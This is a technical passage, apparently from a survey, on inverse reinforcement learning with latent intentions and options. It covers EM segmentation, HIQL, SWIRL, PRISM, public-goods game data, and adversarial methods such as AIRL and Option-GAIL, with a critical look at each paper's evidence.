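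In the earlier example, the taxi goes north at two junctions. After the first turn, the forward totals are 0.45 for "petrol" and 0.30 for "airport", so "petrol" has a probability of 60%. The backward value is higher for "petrol" (0.87) than for "airport" (0.63) because a driver heading for petrol is more likely to go north again. Multiplying the forward and backward values gives 0.3915 for "petrol" and 0.189 for "airport", so the probability of "petrol" at the first junction rises to 67%.

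EM for hidden options goes back to *Probabilistic Inference for Determining Options in Reinforcement Learning* (Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and Paschalidis found that its definition of the hidden variables' probabilities wrongly ignores how future states depend on the current option. The corrected backward pass uses those future states as evidence about the current option. For example, a car that pulls into a petrol station three junctions from now was probably already heading there.

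In the M-step, the worker policies, the terminations and the manager's policy separate into three independent problems. If each is a table with its own entry for every state, the solutions are weighted counts. Writing $w_t(o)$ for $w_t(o,0)+w_t(o,1)$,

$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a} w_t(o)}{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} w_t(o)}, \quad \psi_o(s) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} e_t(o)}{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} w_{t-1}(o)}, \quad \mu(o \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} w_t(o,1)}{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} \sum_{o'} w_t(o',1)}$$

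For the taxi, the refitted chance that "petrol" ends at the second junction is 0.116/0.674, or 17%, down from 20%. The log contains only turns north, so both refitted workers would always go north. Sensible estimates therefore need much longer records.

The result also depends on the initial guess. Two options that start out identical receive identical updates, so EM never separates them. Zhang and Paschalidis prove that EM ends up close to the true policy under conditions that include a good enough starting point. They tested it on a toy world of four positions in a row, with one option that heads left and another that heads right. Some runs settled on bad solutions even with records of 5,000 to 10,000 steps and a starting guess close to the truth. The average error fell exponentially at first, but after about 300 rounds it rose slightly before levelling off, so they suggest stopping early.

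### From worker policies to worker rewards

To turn this into IRL, the observer gives each hidden label $k$ a reward $r_k$ and requires its policy to be the Boltzmann policy for that reward. The E-step works as before. In the M-step, a weighted IRL problem replaces the weighted count of actions:

$$\max_{r_k} \; \sum_t w_t(k)\, \log \pi_{r_k}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This would be slow with most IRL algorithms. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, the paper that introduced HIQL, uses a solver called inverse action-value iteration (IAVI), which obtains the reward from linear equations. With rationality 1, the Boltzmann formula implies that differences in value equal differences in log-probability:

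$$Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,b) = \log \pi_k(a \mid s) - \log \pi_k(b \mid s)$$

Subtracting the discounted value of the next state then leaves the immediate reward:

$$r_k(s,a) = Q_k(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

Suppose a driver heading for petrol goes north nine times out of ten at a junction and south otherwise. North must then be worth $\log 9 = 2.2$ more than south. If the best values after the turn are 3 to the north and 1 to the south, and $\gamma = 0.9$, discounted future value accounts for $0.9 \times (3 - 1) = 1.8$ of the difference, so the immediate rewards must differ by 0.4.

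Since $r_k$ can take any value for each state and action, we can find a reward that reproduces any given policy, as long as the policy gives every action a positive probability. The reward therefore doesn't restrict the worker, and in principle EM would find the same segments if it fitted policies without rewards. So a good fit is not evidence that the labels correspond to goals. Restricting the rewards to a narrower family can change the segment boundaries. For example, Michini and How require each subgoal to be a single state, so some sets of turns fit no subgoal well and the sampler has to divide them.

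### Three models of switching

Methods that fit several rewards differ mainly in when they assume the agent changes from one to another. Some earlier methods assign a single reward to each whole demonstration, so the reward can't change partway through. Dynamic IRL (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the reward as a smoothly changing blend of a few maps. HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM (the Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model of Sheng and colleagues) all assume abrupt switches between $K$ intentions, where the researcher sets $K$.

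In HIQL's Markov chain, the probability of moving from intention $i$ to intention $j$ is a fixed number $\Lambda_{ij}$, and the M-step sets it to the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of steps spent in $i$. If a mouse stays in "water" with probability 0.95 at each step, the intention lasts 20 steps on average, whether the mouse is at the water port or at the other end of the maze. A forward and a backward pass compute the weights, as they do for options. Another version of HIQL learns from sampled transitions without needing a transition model.

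SWIRL adds the current state to the switching probability, $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$, and lets rewards depend on the last $L$ states. This matters if a port gives water only once per visit, because arriving is rewarded but staying is not. Ke and colleagues treat HIQL as the special case with no dependence on place or past states. They handle the history by combining each sequence of $L$ states into one larger state. Sheng and colleagues point out that 127 places and $L=2$ already give 16,129 combinations. Most of these are impossible, since a mouse can only move to a neighbouring place, but the number still grows quickly with $L$.

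PRISM's recurrent network updates a summary of the past at every step and turns it into a probability $f_t(k)$ for each intention. The E-step reduces to one line:

$$w_t(k) = \frac{f_t(k)\, \pi_{r_k}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\, \pi_{r_j}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PRISM assumes that, once the network has processed the observations, the intentions at different steps are independent of one another, so it has no backward pass. The E-step therefore cannot use a driver's arrival at the petrol station to revise the label of an earlier turn. Nothing in this formula makes an intention persist, so for the mouse data Sheng and colleagues add two penalties on rapid changes in $f_t$.

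| | HIQL | SWIRL | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | states and actions | states and actions | states and actions, or other observations |
| Switching depends on | current intention | current intention and state | recorded history |
| Reward depends on | state and action | last $L$ states, possibly also the action | state and action |
| E-step cost for $n$ steps | proportional to $nK^2$ | proportional to $nK^2$ | proportional to $nK$ |
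| Main restriction | place and past events do not affect switching | the window of past states is short and fixed | no direct link between successive intentions |

The time saved in the E-step matters little when there are three intentions. Sheng and colleagues report that on the mouse data, the E-step takes 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round, and fitting the rewards takes most of the rest. On their larger robot dataset, the E-step takes about half the time.

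### Simulations with known intentions

HIQL's first test used a 25-cell grid in which a simulated agent heads for a goal but may give up and return to the start after running into a barrier. HIQL predicted the agent's moves better than dynamic IRL did. HIQL with only one intention also outperformed dynamic IRL, so part of the advantage came from the IAVI solver and not from modelling switches between intentions.

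Ke and colleagues tested recovery of the rewards more directly. Their simulated agent alternated between a home reward and a water reward. It received the water reward for entering or leaving the water cell, but not for staying there. They fitted four versions of the model, which differed in whether switching depended on the state and whether rewards depended on one state or two. Both versions with state-dependent switching recovered the segments accurately, but of the four, only the version that also had two-state rewards recovered the rewards. Accurate segmentation therefore does not guarantee accurate rewards. The successful version also had an advantage that no model has with real animals, because its structure matched the process that generated the data.

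Sheng and colleagues gave their gridworld agent a hidden frustration counter, which rises by one at every barrier. After $c$ encounters, the chance of switching is $0.15c$, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. A Markov chain over two intentions cannot keep such a count, whereas a recurrent network can. PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood, with HIQL close behind. The text also claims the lowest value error for PRISM under both intentions, but the paper's own table contradicts this:

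| Method | Value error, "goal" | Value error, "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two intentions | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| IAVI, one reward | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

A single reward does best on "goal" and worst on "abandon", probably because most of the recorded steps head for the goal. PRISM's lead over HIQL on "goal" is well within the variation between test runs. The evidence for PRISM here is its larger advantage on the "abandon" intention, although all the errors there are high.

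### Mice in a labyrinth

All three methods have been tested on the same recordings of real mice, made by Rosenberg and colleagues (2021). Ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. One end node supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by staying. Earlier IRL studies used short, similar runs of about 20 steps from these recordings. Ke and colleagues instead cut the whole record into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, and Sheng and colleagues used the same format.

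With three intentions, SWIRL found one reward map that favours the water port, one that favours the entrance, and one that favours exploring the rest of the maze, although it was not given the location of the port or the entrance. In the full model, water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port, and home segments usually ended at the entrance. The simpler versions switched rapidly between intentions and produced "water" segments with no visit to the port. The full model's match with port visits is better evidence for its segmentation than likelihood alone, because the port's function is known independently of the model. The intention names are only approximate, though, since reaching the water port from elsewhere still has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the "explore" map.

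PRISM recovered three similar intentions. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these scores are averages per step, the models typically gave the recorded move probabilities of 52% and 48%. Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM with the version of SWIRL that uses two states of history, but Ke and colleagues had found that versions with three or four states fit the labyrinth data better. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a recurrent network beats a longer fixed window.

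### Whether the network has already seen the action

In these experiments, PRISM's network receives the current state and action before it assigns probabilities to the intentions. This is reasonable for labelling a finished recording, since a turn is evidence about what the driver wanted. It is a problem when testing prediction, because the held-out score is supposed to measure the probability the model gives an action before receiving it. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for this score. If they average the intention policies using the network's output, as their training procedure suggests, the score partly measures how well the model predicts an action it has already been given.

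Suppose a driver tosses a coin at every junction to choose between north and south. A predictor that doesn't see the turn in advance cannot average a log-likelihood better than $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ per turn. Suppose also that a model has two intentions, one that goes north 99% of the time and one that goes south 99% of the time. A network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on the matching intention and score $\log 0.99 = -0.01$ without predicting anything. The values it assigns to north and south add up to 1.98, so they are not valid probabilities.

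The possible gain grows with the number of intentions, $K$. We can divide a single policy's actions in each state into $K$ groups of equal total probability, assign one group to each intention, and multiply the probabilities in each group by $K$. A network that receives the action as input can then always select the right group, which adds $\log K$ to the score at every step. Sorting the actions cannot add more than this to the score of the best single policy.

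A simple fix is to give the network only the current state and the actions up to the previous step. Sheng and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with a variant in which the next intention depends on the previous intention and the previous observation. It reached a comparable likelihood, which is some evidence that PRISM's score does not depend on seeing the current action. But they report no figures for this variant, and its reward maps were harder to interpret. Until someone runs the test with this fix, the difference between −0.65 and −0.73 is weak evidence that PRISM predicts mouse behaviour better than SWIRL.

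### Choosing the number of intentions

The problem is more serious for PRISM's robot test, which used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues passed each camera image through a pretrained vision model and sorted the results into 2,048 states, and sorted the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases without using labels, and the boundaries were sharp and consistent across objects and rooms. Sheng and colleagues then named the phases approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. These names are their interpretation, and "grasp" may describe the closing of the gripper more than a goal behind it.

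The table gives the held-out log-likelihood as the number of intentions increases. The last column is calculated from the published figures by adding $\log K$ to the score for one intention.

| Intentions $K$ | Labyrinth | Robot | Robot, one intention plus $\log K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 | −1.83 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 | −1.42 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 | −1.14 |
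| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 | −0.91 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 | −0.73 |

The robot scores are within 0.1 of what a network could achieve just by sorting actions it had already seen. Real prediction could produce equally large gains, and the coherent phases suggest that the network does more than sort, but the scores are consistent with both explanations. The penalties that discourage rapid switching on the mouse data were also set to zero for the robot. On the labyrinth, the gains are far below $\log K$.

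Sheng and colleagues choose four intentions for the robot because segments become too short to interpret at five or more. They choose three for the mice, partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and partly to match SWIRL. They also say the labyrinth score levels off from four intentions, but their figures show it still rising at six, though by less with each added intention. Ke and colleagues tried two to five intentions on the same data and judged three the best fit.

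Even on held-out data, a model's score can keep rising as intentions are added beyond the number of goals an agent has, because an extra intention can make up for something missing elsewhere in the model. If a mouse's reward depends on whether it has just drunk, and the model's state leaves this out, a new intention for "has just drunk" will improve the predictions. A model whose state includes more history may not need that intention. The best number of intentions therefore depends on how the researcher defines the state and the reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* presents the number as a choice about the level of detail, which researchers make according to their expertise and scientific interest. That is a sensible way to describe behaviour, but a number chosen this way does not establish how many goals the animal has.

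### Cooperation and defection in public-goods games

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied HIQL to people. In a public-goods game, each player chooses how much money to put into a common pot each round. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the players, so a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor. The action is the player's contribution, and the state is the average contribution of the others. The data are 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in earlier experiments.

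Hausladen and colleagues grouped the players by the shape of their contributions over time, then fitted a separate HIQL model to each group. They settled on two intentions, which they named cooperative and defective after seeing which one rose with the players' contributions. Some groups held one intention throughout, which matches the persistent free riders and steady cooperators of earlier research. Another 21.4% of all participants, whom they call Switchers, reversed their intention every two or three rounds. Switchers made up 41% of players in games of seven rounds, 34% in games of ten, 10% in games of twenty and none in games of thirty.

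The evidence of hidden intentions is weakest for the Switchers, whose estimated chance of switching is between 39% and 48% per round. At exactly 50%, the intention in one round would give no information about the next. The choices would follow a fixed mixture of the two policies, and one noisy policy would fit just as well. At the estimated rates, a player who alternates between intentions makes choices very similar to those of an erratic player, although Hausladen and colleagues argue that the pattern reflects neither noise nor gradual learning. The grouping does not settle the question either, because in the ten-round games the Switchers were on average no closer to each other than to the nearest other group.

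Hausladen and colleagues choose two intentions, although their Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores support only one. BIC penalises a model for each extra parameter, and a lower score is conventionally better. Here it rises with every added intention, by 75.2 from one to two and by 88.7 from two to three. They choose two because that step brings the largest gain in held-out log-likelihood, 0.66, and the smallest rise in BIC. The reported log-likelihoods look like averages per decision. If they computed BIC from these averages instead of the total, it would rise with extra intentions almost regardless of the data. Computed from the total, a gain of 0.66 per decision over just 1,000 decisions should lower BIC by 1,320 before any penalty.

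### What the switching is for

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM include no reward that explains the switching, so their predictions can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the water port in the labyrinth runs dry. A thirsty mouse might search for longer, or give up and stay at home, depending on what it gains from each. HIQL would still predict switches to "water" at the old rate. SWIRL's switching probabilities would still be tied to the places where mice used to switch, and PRISM's network would extrapolate from histories in which the port worked. To work out how the mouse should change its plans, an observer would need values for the manager's choices, such as how much the mouse gains from drinking now compared with resting first.

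The workers in these models also ignore what comes after the current intention. HIQL and PRISM compute the value of a move under "water" as if the mouse would pursue water forever. SWIRL likewise treats each intention as a separate decision problem. With PRISM's discount factor of 0.97, a reward 30 steps away still counts for 40% of its value, so rewards beyond the end of a ten-step intention can still affect the result. The models also have no exit value to connect the end of one intention to the start of the next. If a mouse approaches the port from the side nearer home because it plans to go home afterwards, the model has to attribute that preference to the water reward.

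## Learning a reward for each option with gradients and discriminators

The tests of HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM all used a finite list of states. A walking robot's state consists of joint angles and speeds that never repeat exactly, so an observer cannot count how often an action followed a state. The usual solution is function approximation, in which a formula or neural network with adjustable parameters computes a policy or reward for any state, even one absent from the record.

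Researchers have combined function approximation with options in two ways. One is to assume that the demonstrator (the "expert") could not do better by adjusting its parameters, and to look for rewards that make this true. The other is to train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and to reward the learner when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's.

### Rewards that leave the expert nothing to improve

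Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations that already carry option labels. Their method, OCR-IRL, also needs the manager's policy and a formula for each worker policy and termination probability, with parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$. If the expert's return is at a maximum, a tiny change in any parameter leaves it unchanged. For the worker policies and the terminations, this gives two first-order conditions:

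$$\sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_o(a \mid s)\, Q(s,o,a) = 0$$

$$\sum_{s,o} d_1(s,o)\, \nabla_\phi \psi_o(s)\, \big(q(s,o) - v_\mu(s)\big) = 0$$

Here $d(s,o)$ is the discounted number of times the expert is in state $s$ while option $o$ is active, and $d_1$ is the same count started one step later. $Q(s,o,a)$ is the value of action $a$ under option $o$, and $q(s,o)$ is its average over the worker's actions. As before, $v_\mu(s)$ is the value of handing control back to the manager. Both conditions are linear in $Q$, so the observer can find all the solutions with standard linear algebra.

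If the expert can set every probability separately, only rewards that make all its choices equally good satisfy the conditions, so the conditions are less informative about the expert than they seem. Suppose a taxi driver can set the probability of going north separately at every junction and for every option. If north were even slightly better than south, the driver could gain by going north more often, so a driver who goes north 90% of the time must find the two turns equally good. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the same 90% implied a difference in value of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Likewise, if "petrol" ends at a junction with probability 0.2, the driver must be indifferent between continuing with it and choosing again.

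OCR-IRL can learn something only if the policy has fewer parameters than there are choices to explain. If one parameter sets the probability of going north at two equally busy junctions, going north can be better by 1 at the first junction as long as it is worse by 1 at the second. The recovered reward therefore depends on the formula the observer chose for the policy as well as on the driver's behaviour.

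To turn values into rewards, Hwang and colleagues subtract the value of arriving in the state with the option in force:

$$r_o(s,a) = Q(s,o,a) - q(s,o) + \psi_o(s)\,\big(q(s,o) - v_\mu(s)\big)$$

The result differs between options, but it comes from a return that both levels share. A feudal worker would instead have a private reward and would not use $v_\mu$.

A zero slope can also mark a minimum. If a driver's average speed is 50, the returns $-(x-50)^2$ and $+(x-50)^2$ both have zero slope there, but the second makes 50 the worst possible speed. The second-order condition rules this out by requiring the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return, to be negative definite. Because the condition rarely holds exactly in practice, Hwang and colleagues use a substitute. They discard candidate rewards whose Hessians have mixed signs, flip the sign of those that curve upwards, and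 combine the rest with weights $w_i$ that solve

$$\min_w \; \sum_i w_i \big( \lambda_\theta \operatorname{tr} H^\theta_i + \lambda_\phi \operatorname{tr} H^\phi_i \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i^2 = 1$$

$H^\theta_i$ and $H^\phi_i$ are the Hessians under candidate $i$, the trace sums the second derivatives with respect to each parameter, and $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda_\phi$ put the two parts on the same scale. The rule favours rewards with a sharp peak at the expert's behaviour, where small departures greatly reduce the return. Such rewards are convenient for training a new agent, but the data do not imply that the expert's own reward has the sharpest peak.

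One test used a grid of four rooms in which each move failed with probability 1/3. Hwang and colleagues took the options from a separate learning algorithm and used them to generate 50 demonstrations. New agents learned faster from OCR-IRL's reward than from the task's own reward or the maximum-entropy IRL reward. When the goal moved elsewhere in the same room, a mixture of 80% OCR-IRL reward and 20% default reward worked best, while the maximum-entropy reward did not help.

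In another test, a car with a weak engine had to gather speed in a valley before it could climb a hill. Hwang and colleagues built one option for gaining speed and another for reaching the top. With noise-free demonstrations, an agent using the recovered reward found the best policy after one round of training. As the demonstrations became noisier, copying the expert's actions worked less well, but the recovered reward still led to good policies.

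In both tasks, they merged the option rewards into a single reward before training the new agent, so the results support the merged reward but do not test any individual option's reward. The manager's reward is missing because neither first-order condition varies the manager's policy.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward and AIRL does

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It alternates between training a learner's policy and training a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. If $d_E$ and $d_L$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner produce each pair, the best possible discriminator is

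$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_L(s,a)}$$

The learner's reward is high where $D$ is high. The exact formula varies between versions of GAIL. With $\log D - \log(1-D)$, the reward is $\log (d_E/d_L)$.

Suppose the expert and the learner pass a junction equally often, and the expert goes north 90% of the time and the learner 60%. The learner's reward is $\log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$ for north and $\log(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$ for south, so it goes north more often. If it overshoots to 95%, the rewards become −0.05 for north and 0.69 for south, so it goes north less often. At 90%, both rewards are zero and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. Because the GAIL reward reflects how the learner differs from the expert, a new learner trained on this final discriminator would have no reason to prefer either turn.

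Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, builds the learner's own policy into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi_L(a \mid s)}$$

Only $f$ is trained here. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ must again be 0.5, which now requires $\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a \mid s)$. At the junction, $f$ is $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ for north and $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ for south. The difference is again 2.2, and it remains after training ends.

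This $f$ still mixes the reward with the layout of the roads. Let the petrol station be worth 10 on arrival and other junctions nothing, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Ignoring noise, a junction one step away has value 9, and one two steps away has value 8.1. Driving from the nearer junction to the farther one then scores $0.9 \times 8.1 - 9 = -1.71$. If roadworks close the direct road, the driver needs to turn back, but $f$ still penalises this. AIRL therefore has a version that splits $f$ in two:

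$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

In the ideal case, $g$ equals the reward up to a constant and $h$ is the value of the state. An observer with $g$ and a new map can compute the detour.

The split is guaranteed only under strong conditions. The expert must follow the Boltzmann model, training must reach its optimum, the true reward must depend only on the state, and actions must have deterministic outcomes. The states must also be linked closely enough that a term in the current state cannot be replaced by a term in the next. A one-way ring road does not meet this last condition, since each junction has only one successor.

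### One discriminator for each option

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, gave every option its own discriminator $D_o(s)$ as well as its own policy. The manager's probabilities $\mu(o \mid s)$ weight the discriminators' losses:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\, L_o(s) \Big] + L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_o$ is the classification loss for option $o$, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ contains penalties that push the options to specialise. The discriminators compare the states that the expert and learner visit, not their actions.

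OptionGAN chooses an option from the current state alone, regardless of the previous option. It therefore has trouble with the taxi that goes north at ten junctions on the way to the petrol station and south at the same junctions on the way back. At each junction, the probabilities of choosing "petrol" and "airport" would be the same in both directions. Its rewards also come from ordinary classifiers, so they approach a constant as the learner improves, as in GAIL.

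Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, gave each option a discriminator in the AIRL form, with

$$f_o(s,a,s') = r_o(s) + \gamma v_\mu(s') - v_\mu(s)$$

This method also learns termination probabilities, so an option can persist. The discriminator loss at each step includes the losses at later steps, weighted by the chance that the option continues or ends. The method outputs a separate reward $r_o$ for each option.

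Those rewards may not be separate goals, though. Venuto and colleagues conclude from their convergence analysis that $r_o(s) = r^*(s) + c_o$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $c_o$ is a constant for the option. If that holds, the rewards for "petrol" and "airport" favour the same places. If the learned rewards favour different places, as an observer looking for worker goals would hope, the analysis does not apply to them. The value function in $f_o$ is the manager's, so oIRL, like OCR-IRL, assumes a reward that both levels share.

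The experiments trained an agent in one environment and tested it in another where its body or the layout was different. "Ant" is a simulated four-legged robot, tested with all its legs doubled in length ("big") or with one leg shortened ("amputated"). The figures are mean rewards.

| Test | AIRL | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling, big ant | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
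| Crawling, amputated ant | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Grid with a moved gap in the lava | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Pushing a block aside, big ant | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Options helped most with pushing the block, a task with clear stages. Venuto and colleagues write that oIRL beat AIRL on both crawling tests, but the version with two options did worse on the amputated ant. More importantly, they moved the trained policy to the new environment without retraining it there with the recovered reward. The table therefore shows that policies with options performed better after the change, but it does not test whether the reward itself carries over, which is the main advantage claimed for the AIRL form.

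### Matching the expert's options

Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, noticed that matching states and actions says nothing about the options behind them. Suppose an expert heads north under "petrol" and south under "airport", and uses each half the time. A learner with one option that picks a turn at random can produce the same frequencies. Their method, Option-GAIL, therefore compares the expert and learner on a longer tuple that includes the current option $o$ and the previous one $o'$:

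$$\rho(s,a,o,o') = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, o_t = o,\, o_{t-1} = o') \Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Jing and colleagues prove that only one pair of manager and worker policies produces any given $\rho$. They fold terminations into a manager that chooses at every step:

$$\pi_H(o \mid s, o') = \psi_{o'}(s)\, \mu(o \mid s) + \big(1 - \psi_{o'}(s)\big)\, \mathbf{1}(o = o')$$

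They also assume that when an option ends, the manager always picks a different one. This excludes histories in which "petrol" ends and the manager picks it again immediately.

The expert's demonstrations contain no options, so the method fills them in. Like expectation-maximisation, it alternates between two stages:

1. Use the learner's current policies to find the most probable sequence of options for each demonstration, and attach it as a label.
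2. Train a discriminator on $(s,a,o,o')$ to separate the labelled demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour, then train the manager and workers to fool it. The manager's problem has $(s_t, o_{t-1})$ as its state and $o_t$ as its action. The worker's has $(s_t, o_t)$ as its state and $a_t$ as its action.

The first stage uses the Viterbi algorithm, which replaces the sum in the forward pass with a maximum:

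$$m_t(o) = \pi_o(a_t \mid s_t)\, \max_{o'} \big[ m_{t-1}(o')\, \pi_H(o \mid s_t, o') \big]$$

In the small taxi example, the driver goes north with probability 0.9 under "petrol" and 0.6 under "airport". The option continues or is chosen again with probability 0.9, and changes with probability 0.1. After two turns north, the best sequence ending in "petrol" has probability 0.365 and the best ending in "airport" has 0.162. The algorithm therefore labels both turns "petrol" and ignores the other explanations, which together have a 37% chance of being right. If the driver then goes south at a third junction, the best probabilities become 0.033 for "petrol" and 0.058 for "airport". The best sequence is now "airport" at all three junctions, so the labels for the first two turns change from "petrol" to "airport".

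The uniqueness proof doesn't extend to these decoded options, because $\rho$ determines the hierarchy only when the expert's options are given, and here the learner's own policies supply them. For example, a learner that uses option 1 for everything will label the whole demonstration "option 1", and its behaviour can then match the labelled demonstration perfectly. The convergence proof assumes that the labels are drawn at random from their probabilities, but Jing and colleagues report that training still converged when they used the single best sequence instead.

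The Option-GAIL experiments used a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, an ant that must push a block out of the way, and a robot arm that closes a microwave door. Each score is the best average reward reached during training.

| | Hopper | Walker | Ant and block | Microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 3,656 | 5,006 | 116.6 | 149.7 |
| GAIL | 535 | 2,788 | 54.8 | 39.1 |
| Hierarchical imitation by likelihood | 971 | 3,093 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
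| Options in the learner, but not matched | 3,697 | 3,688 | 20.5 | 57.0 |
| Option-GAIL | 3,700 | 4,837 | 95.0 | 100.7 |

The third row is the method of Zhang and Paschalidis. Matching the options made no real difference on the hopper but raised the ant's score from 20.5 to 95.0. Further tests on the walker showed that the labels and the previous option both contribute. The manager hardly switched options when the demonstrations had random labels, and performance dropped without the previous option in the discriminator.

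These experiments give little information about an expert's real options. The hopper and walker demonstrations came from an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy with no hierarchy. When Jing and colleagues allowed the hopper between three and six options, the learner settled on three, although the expert had none. They also show that the learner switches options at the same points as the expert, but they decoded the expert's switches using the learner's policies.

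### Keeping the options distinct

A learner with several options can still end up using only one. An extra training term can discourage this by requiring the option labels to carry information about behaviour. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses directed information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the labels when each label may depend only on the past. Ordinary mutual information would let each label depend on the whole trajectory. This works for labelling a finished recording, but an agent in the middle of a task has to choose its next option without knowing the rest of the trajectory.

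Directed-Info GAIL trains in two stages. First, an encoder network picks a label from the current state and the previous label, and a decoder predicts the expert's action from the state and the label. The encoder does not receive the current action, so it avoids the leak that made PRISM's scores hard to interpret. In the second stage, Sharma and colleagues freeze the encoder, which serves as the manager, and train the workers with GAIL. The workers receive an extra reward for reaching states where the encoder would choose the label currently in use.

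On the walker, the first stage alone scored 1,550, the full method 5,084 and plain GAIL 4,858. On the hopper, the scores were 499, 3,662 and 3,623. Sharma and colleagues describe the full method as comparable to GAIL, but it also outputs segments. Because the second stage uses GAIL, the full method ends without a reward for the options.

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, combined the longer tuple of Option-GAIL, the AIRL discriminator and a directed-information term, and trained both levels together. In their method, H-AIRL, the directed-information term is

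$$L_{DI} = \sum_t \Big( H(o_t \mid \text{past}) + \mathbb{E}\big[ \log q(o_t \mid \text{past}, a_t, s_{t+1}) \big] \Big)$$

"Past" means everything up to the manager's choice, including earlier options. The entropy $H$ is high when the manager's choice is hard to predict. The network $q$ predicts the option from the action and state that follow, and the second part is close to zero when the prediction is good. The table gives the value per step for a manager that drives a taxi through similar junctions.

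| Hierarchy | Entropy | Guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option all the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice between two identical options | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Random choice between "90% north" and "90% south" | 0.69 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| Random choice between "always north" and "always south" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The entropy part encourages the manager to use more than one option, and the guessing part encourages the workers to behave differently. Sharma and colleagues drop the entropy part in practice. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal object that the remaining quantity is never above zero and is trivial to maximise. Using a single option for everything reaches the maximum, although in Directed-Info GAIL the frozen encoder limits how far the labels can collapse.

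The full term has its own bias when used to infer goals. Suppose an expert has no options and tosses a coin at each junction. A learner with one random option reproduces this behaviour exactly, and so does a learner whose manager tosses the coin to choose between "always north" and "always south". The term adds 0.69 per step for the two-option learner, so distinct options in the result may come from the training objective and not from the expert.

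H-AIRL's discriminator compares $\exp f(s,o',o,a)$ with the joint probability $\pi_H(o \mid s,o')\,\pi_o(a \mid s)$. At the optimum,

$$f(s,o',o,a) = \log \pi_H(o \mid s,o') + \log \pi_o(a \mid s)$$

If the driver continues with "petrol" with probability 0.9 and goes north with probability 0.9, $f$ is $\log 0.81 = -0.21$. This single reward covers both the manager's choice and the worker's action. It can't be split uniquely into a reward for each level, because moving any amount that depends only on $s$ and $o$ from one level to the other leaves the total unchanged. The formula also lacks AIRL's split into reward and value, so the recovered reward remains tied to the environment in which the expert acted.

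The main comparison tested the effect of each component:

| | Hopper | Walker | Ant and block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,140 ± 712 | 5,318 ± 100 | 116.0 ± 4.0 |
| H-AIRL | 3,502 ± 111 | 4,354 ± 193 | 113.9 ± 2.5 |
| Without directed information | 1,841 ± 401 | 3,951 ± 631 | 81.6 ± 39.8 |
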